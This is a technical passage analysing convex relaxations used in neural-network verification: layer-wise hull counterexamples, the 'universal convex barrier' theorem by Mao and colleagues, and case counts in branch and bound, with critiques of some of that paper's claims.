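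α,β-CROWN is the clearest exception, since its team lists both GCP-CROWN and BICCOS among its components. But the team describes bound propagation and branch and bound as the core of the tool, with cuts used to tighten the bounds further. For smaller networks, it also uses integer programming, with intervals from α-CROWN.

Almost all tools relax activations one neuron at a time, but they don't treat neurons as independent when they search for a proof. A case that fixes the signs of ten neurons constrains them jointly, and NeuralSAT's learned clauses link neurons as directly as a cut does.

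The competition does not measure how much the cuts contribute. Vibecheck proved only 35 fewer properties than α,β-CROWN in the main track, although its description lists no cutting-plane method. Some of its proofs may depend on cuts anyway, because it calls an integer-programming solver, and such solvers generate cuts themselves.

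## What joint relaxations can and cannot achieve

Joint relaxations get past the single-neuron limit, but Mao and colleagues (ICLR 2026) prove that, for some networks, treating more neurons together cannot give exact bounds unless the relaxation covers the whole network at once, however much computing power the verifier has. They formalised all the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so the theorems are not in doubt, but some of the conclusions the paper draws from them are open to question.

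### The exact hull of each layer

The paper studies a relaxation much tighter than any verifier uses. It counts affine steps and ReLU steps as separate layers and works through the network from the input:

1. Start with the input region, which must be convex with flat sides.
2. At an affine layer, keep the equations. Nothing is lost here.
3. At a ReLU layer, pair every pre-activation vector in the current set with its true post-activation vector, and take the convex hull of all these pairs.
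4. Pass the post-activation vectors that occur in this hull on to the next layer, and repeat.

A linear program then minimises the output subject to all the constraints. kPoly and PRIMA approximate this relaxation with small groups of neurons. The full relaxation is infeasible to compute for a wide layer, but any relaxation whose constraints each involve a single layer is at most as tight, so limits proved for the full relaxation apply to those relaxations too.

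On the example network, the layer hull bounds x₇ exactly, because the reachable pairs (x₅, x₆) already form a convex set.

### A spurious point that later layers cannot remove

The paper's counterexample has two inputs, v₁ and v₂, each in [−1, 1]. The first layer has the pre-activations

x₁ = −v₁ − 1.5v₂ − 0.5 and x₂ = −v₁ + 1.5v₂ − 0.5,

and ReLUs turn these into u₁ and u₂. The remaining layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, with two ReLUs for each absolute value.

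The pre-activations add up to −2v₁ − 1, which is at most 1. If both are positive, then u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1, and the pair (u₁, u₂) lies in the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). If only one is positive, the other neuron outputs 0 and the positive one can reach 2. The reachable set is therefore the triangle plus two line segments that extend along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2). In the triangle, the network's output is 2 − u₁ − u₂, which is at least 1. On each segment, one of the two absolute values equals 1, so the output is at least 1 there too. The true minimum is 1.

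The convex hull of this set is the larger triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). It contains the point (1, 1), halfway between the tips of the spikes, and the output at that point would be 0. The inputs (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) produce the two tips. Averaging these two cases gives the input (−1, 0), the pre-activations (0.5, 0.5) and the post-activations (1, 1), but the true post-activations for that input are (0.5, 0.5).

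The layer hull is still a large improvement on separate triangles, which allow u₁ + u₂ to reach 2.8. The hull lowers this bound to 2, the true maximum. It still contains some points that the layer cannot output, but any convex set that contains all the true outputs must include those points too.

Constraints on later layers cannot correct the error. Step 4 passes (1, 1) on as a possible input to the next layer, and a sound relaxation of that layer must allow the true output for every input it receives. The point (1, 1) and its output of 0 therefore satisfy all the later constraints, so the lower bound is at most 0. It is exactly 0 because a sum of ReLUs is never negative.

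The same argument works wherever a network is cut in two. If f₁ is the first part and f₂ the second, the lower bound can't exceed the minimum of f₂ over the convex hull of f₁'s possible outputs. The bound is therefore too low whenever that minimum is below the minimum of f₂ over the outputs f₁ can actually produce. The earlier network with one input and a bent path of outputs is a smaller case of this.

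### Errors of any size

Multiplying the counterexample's output weights by 1,000 raises the true minimum to 1,000 and leaves the bound at 0. Mao and colleagues use this scaling to prove that, for any input region with more than one point and any number T, some network has an error of at least T.

That sounds worse than it is, since the multiplication also stretches the true range of the output by a factor of 1,000. An appendix deals with this objection by comparing the width of the proved range with the width of the true one, and shows that the ratio can be arbitrarily large too. The appendix uses a network that approximates a product, but a smaller network shows the same effect:

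ReLU(v) − ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − v)), for v between −1 and 1.

The output is always 0, because both terms equal v when v is positive and 0 when v is negative. The two ReLUs in the first layer, ReLU(v) and ReLU(1 − v), trace a path from (0, 2) to (0, 1) and then to (1, 0). The hull of this path contains (1/2, 1), the midpoint between its ends, where the network's output would be 1/2. So the tightest possible layer-by-layer relaxation allows a range of width 1/2. Multiplying the output by a large enough constant makes the proved range as wide as one likes, while the true output stays 0.

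### Relaxations that span several layers

A verifier could take the hull of several consecutive layers together. If the hull spans the whole network, the bounds are exact. Mao and colleagues prove that spanning a fixed share of the layers, such as 90%, does not guarantee exact bounds, however close that share is to 100%.

They start from the counterexample and insert layers between its two parts that pass u₁ and u₂ on unchanged, which ReLUs can do because u₁ and u₂ are never negative. With enough of these identity layers, no hull includes neurons from both parts. Only the pair (u₁, u₂) then connects the two parts, and the constraints from the first part allow any point in the convex hull of the pair's possible values, including (1, 1). At that point the second part outputs 0, as before.

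The counterexample has five layers, two before the pair (u₁, u₂) and three after it. The paper's formula gives these sizes for the padded network:

| Share of layers in each hull | Layers in each hull | Identity layers | Total layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 7 | 12 |
| 90% | 54 | 55 | 60 |
| 99% | 594 | 595 | 600 |

For this network, a verifier could delete the identity layers before it starts and take the hull of all five remaining layers. The result therefore depends on how a network is written as well as on the function it computes.

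The paper's version for sigmoid and tanh networks is harder to dismiss, because those activations cannot pass a value on unchanged. It starts with two reachable points whose midpoint is unreachable. An affine layer moves the two points to, say, −2 and 2 in every coordinate, which puts the midpoint at 0. The sigmoid turns −2, 2 and 0 into 0.119, 0.881 and 0.5, so the midpoint is still halfway between the other two. Another affine layer maps them back to −2, 2 and 0, and the network can repeat this as often as necessary. The midpoint remains the average of two reachable points at every layer, so every hull that ends within these layers contains it. It also stays unreachable, because the sigmoid is strictly increasing and never merges two different points. The layers change most other values, so a verifier cannot simply delete them.

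Mao and colleagues call the result the universal convex barrier and argue that "single-neuron barrier" was a misnomer. The theorem applies to relaxations in which each constraint spans a limited share of the layers. Convexity alone isn't the obstacle, since the hull of the whole network is convex and exact. The theorem covers kPoly, PRIMA and the hull over a neuron's inputs, but not GCP-CROWN's cuts, which can combine variables from any layers and which the paper classes as a looser version of the whole-network hull. Enough of these cuts could give exact bounds without contradicting the theorem, although the hardness of verification makes it unlikely that a verifier could always find them quickly. A full semidefinite relaxation also falls outside the theorem because one matrix links all the layers, but its bounds are often inexact for other reasons.

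The barrier theorem shows that every relaxation of this kind fails badly on some specially built network, but it does not establish how much a tighter relaxation gains on trained ones. It therefore does not support the claim, made in a conference poster by Mao and colleagues, that the barrier discourages giving up speed for more precision than current methods have. OptC2V is subject to the barrier, yet it verified many more digit images than the linear program with triangles did. Whether such a gain justifies the extra time has to be measured.

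### Fitting the network to the relaxation

The paper's first positive result resembles the idea behind certified training, since it changes the network rather than the relaxation. For every continuous piecewise linear function and every input region of the kind described above, some ReLU network computes the function on that region, and the layer hull gives exact bounds for that network.

The proof clips the output. Let f be any network for the function, with true minimum m and true maximum M on the region. One way to write the clipped network is

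M − ReLU(M − m − ReLU(f − m)).

For real inputs, f already lies between m and M, so clipping only changes the values that the relaxation wrongly allows, moving them back to m or M. But building this network requires knowing m and M, which the verifier was supposed to find. The theorem therefore proves that a suitable network exists but gives no way to use it for verification.

The poster sketches an earlier proof, which the paper has since replaced, that copies the inputs into every hidden layer so that the last layer has access to them. Copying is not enough in the counterexample, because the hull of the first layer already contains the input (−1, 0) together with the post-activations (1, 1). A copied input only carries this false combination forward, so the bound stays at 0.

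Mao and colleagues claim in their abstract that single-neuron relaxations cannot achieve exact bounds through a changed network. The evidence is Baader and colleagues' theorem about the maximum of two inputs, but that theorem requires one network to have exact bounds on every input box. Mao and colleagues' own theorem fixes the region first and then chooses the network.

With the region fixed in advance, even interval arithmetic succeeds. In the clipped network, the inner ReLU is at least 0, so the outer one receives at most M − m. Its output therefore lies between 0 and M − m, and the network's output lies between m and M. For the maximum of p and q on the unit square, the network

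1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(q + ReLU(p − q)))

gets the exact range from 0 to 1 from intervals alone. Clipping therefore does not separate joint relaxations from single-neuron ones.

Mao and colleagues suggest that certified training may work better with multi-neuron relaxations, because every piecewise linear function can be expressed by some network that these relaxations bound exactly. But the existence of such a network is little evidence that training would find it. Nobody has yet trained networks with these relaxations, and tighter single-neuron relaxations helped only after researchers smoothed the loss.

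### A fair comparison: the maximum network

The two kinds of relaxation do give different results on the ordinary network for the maximum of p and q, q + ReLU(p − q). Let p and q lie between 0 and 1, let a = p − q be the pre-activation and let c = ReLU(a). A second, stable neuron in the same layer passes q on.

The triangle gives the upper bound of 1.5 calculated earlier. Grouping unstable neurons, as kPoly does, cannot improve this bound for any group size, because the layer has only one unstable neuron.

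The dependency that matters is between the unstable neuron and the stable one. The possible pairs (a, q) fill a parallelogram with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1), and at these corners c equals 0, 1, 0 and 0. The hull of the four resulting points is a tetrahedron with the faces

- c ≥ 0
- c ≥ a
- c ≤ 1 − q
- c ≤ a + q

The third inequality gives c + q ≤ 1, which is the exact maximum. The upper bounds, 1 − q and a + q = p, are the same as those from relaxing the ReLU together with its inputs.

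This result holds on every box and does not depend on knowing the answer. The output is a linear function of the variables in the hull, so its minimum and maximum over the hull are the same as over the values those variables can actually take.

It also extends to the maximum of d numbers if the network compares the largest number so far with the next one. The next number does not depend on the earlier ones, so the pair again fills a box, and the same argument applies at each comparison. Each comparison adds two upper inequalities, so the number of constraints grows in proportion to d. The exact answer is always 1, but with triangles the errors accumulate. If one comparison has the upper bound Y, the next has Y + 1/(Y + 1), which gives 1.5 for two numbers, 1.9 for three and about 2.2 for four.

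### Counting cases

Even the exact layer hull fails on some networks, so Mao and colleagues recommend using joint relaxations inside branch and bound. To compare joint relaxations with single-neuron ones, they define partition complexity as the largest number of final cases the search can end with, across all orders of splitting the neurons.

The number of cases depends on when the search can stop splitting them. With a single-neuron relaxation, it continues until a case has no unstable neurons left. With the layer hull, it can stop once every layer maps the case's inputs to a convex set, even though some neurons may still be unstable, because the hull of a convex set is the set itself and so adds no spurious points.

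The paper proves that a search using the layer hull never needs more cases than one using a single-neuron relaxation. Splitting the final cases of any finished hull search until no neuron is unstable gives a valid search for the single-neuron relaxation, with at least as many final cases as the original.

The paper's example of an exponential difference is the maximum of d numbers, but a better splitting order and stopping rule reduce the difference to one case versus d cases.

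The proposition establishes that a joint relaxation needs no more cases than a single-neuron one, but the surrounding text often claims that it needs fewer. The paper's discussion claims strictly lower partition complexity, and the poster claims a strictly smaller worst-case count for every problem. The paper notes an exception, since a network without unstable neurons needs one case under either relaxation. The counts can also be equal when a network has unstable neurons. For example, a network with the outputs v + 1 and ReLU(v), for v between −1 and 1, has one unstable neuron and a bent set of outputs, so both relaxations need two cases.

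Practical verifiers also use a different stopping rule. They close a case once its bound proves the property, whether or not the bound is exact. The counterexample shows what this does to the comparison. The table gives the weakest lower bound among the cases, with all intervals recomputed after each split:

| Splits | Cases | Separate triangles | Exact layer hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
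| On the sign of x₁ | 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Also on the sign of x₂ where x₁ ≥ 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Verifying that the output exceeds 0.4 takes two cases with the hull and three with the triangles. If the threshold is 0.6 instead, both take three cases, so computing the hulls has no benefit.

The count also leaves out how long each case takes. Computing the exact layer hull can take exponential time for a single case. Checking whether a layer's outputs form a convex set, and dividing them into convex pieces if they do not, may also be slow. Mao and colleagues leave a practical algorithm to future work and acknowledge on their poster that fewer cases do not directly imply a shorter running time. The maximum network is a favourable example because its hulls need so few inequalities. MN-BaB is the better guide for trained networks. Its joint constraints eliminated a great many cases but allowed few additional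 images to be verified.

MN-BaB, the verifier by Ferrari and colleagues, also contradicts the paper's statement that all existing branch-and-bound methods bound their cases with single-neuron relaxations, as do GCP-CROWN and BICCOS. The paper's appendix cites MN-BaB as combining branch-and-bound with joint relaxations. Existing verifiers therefore already implemented the recommendation in a form that needs less computation, using a limited number of joint constraints instead of the full hull.
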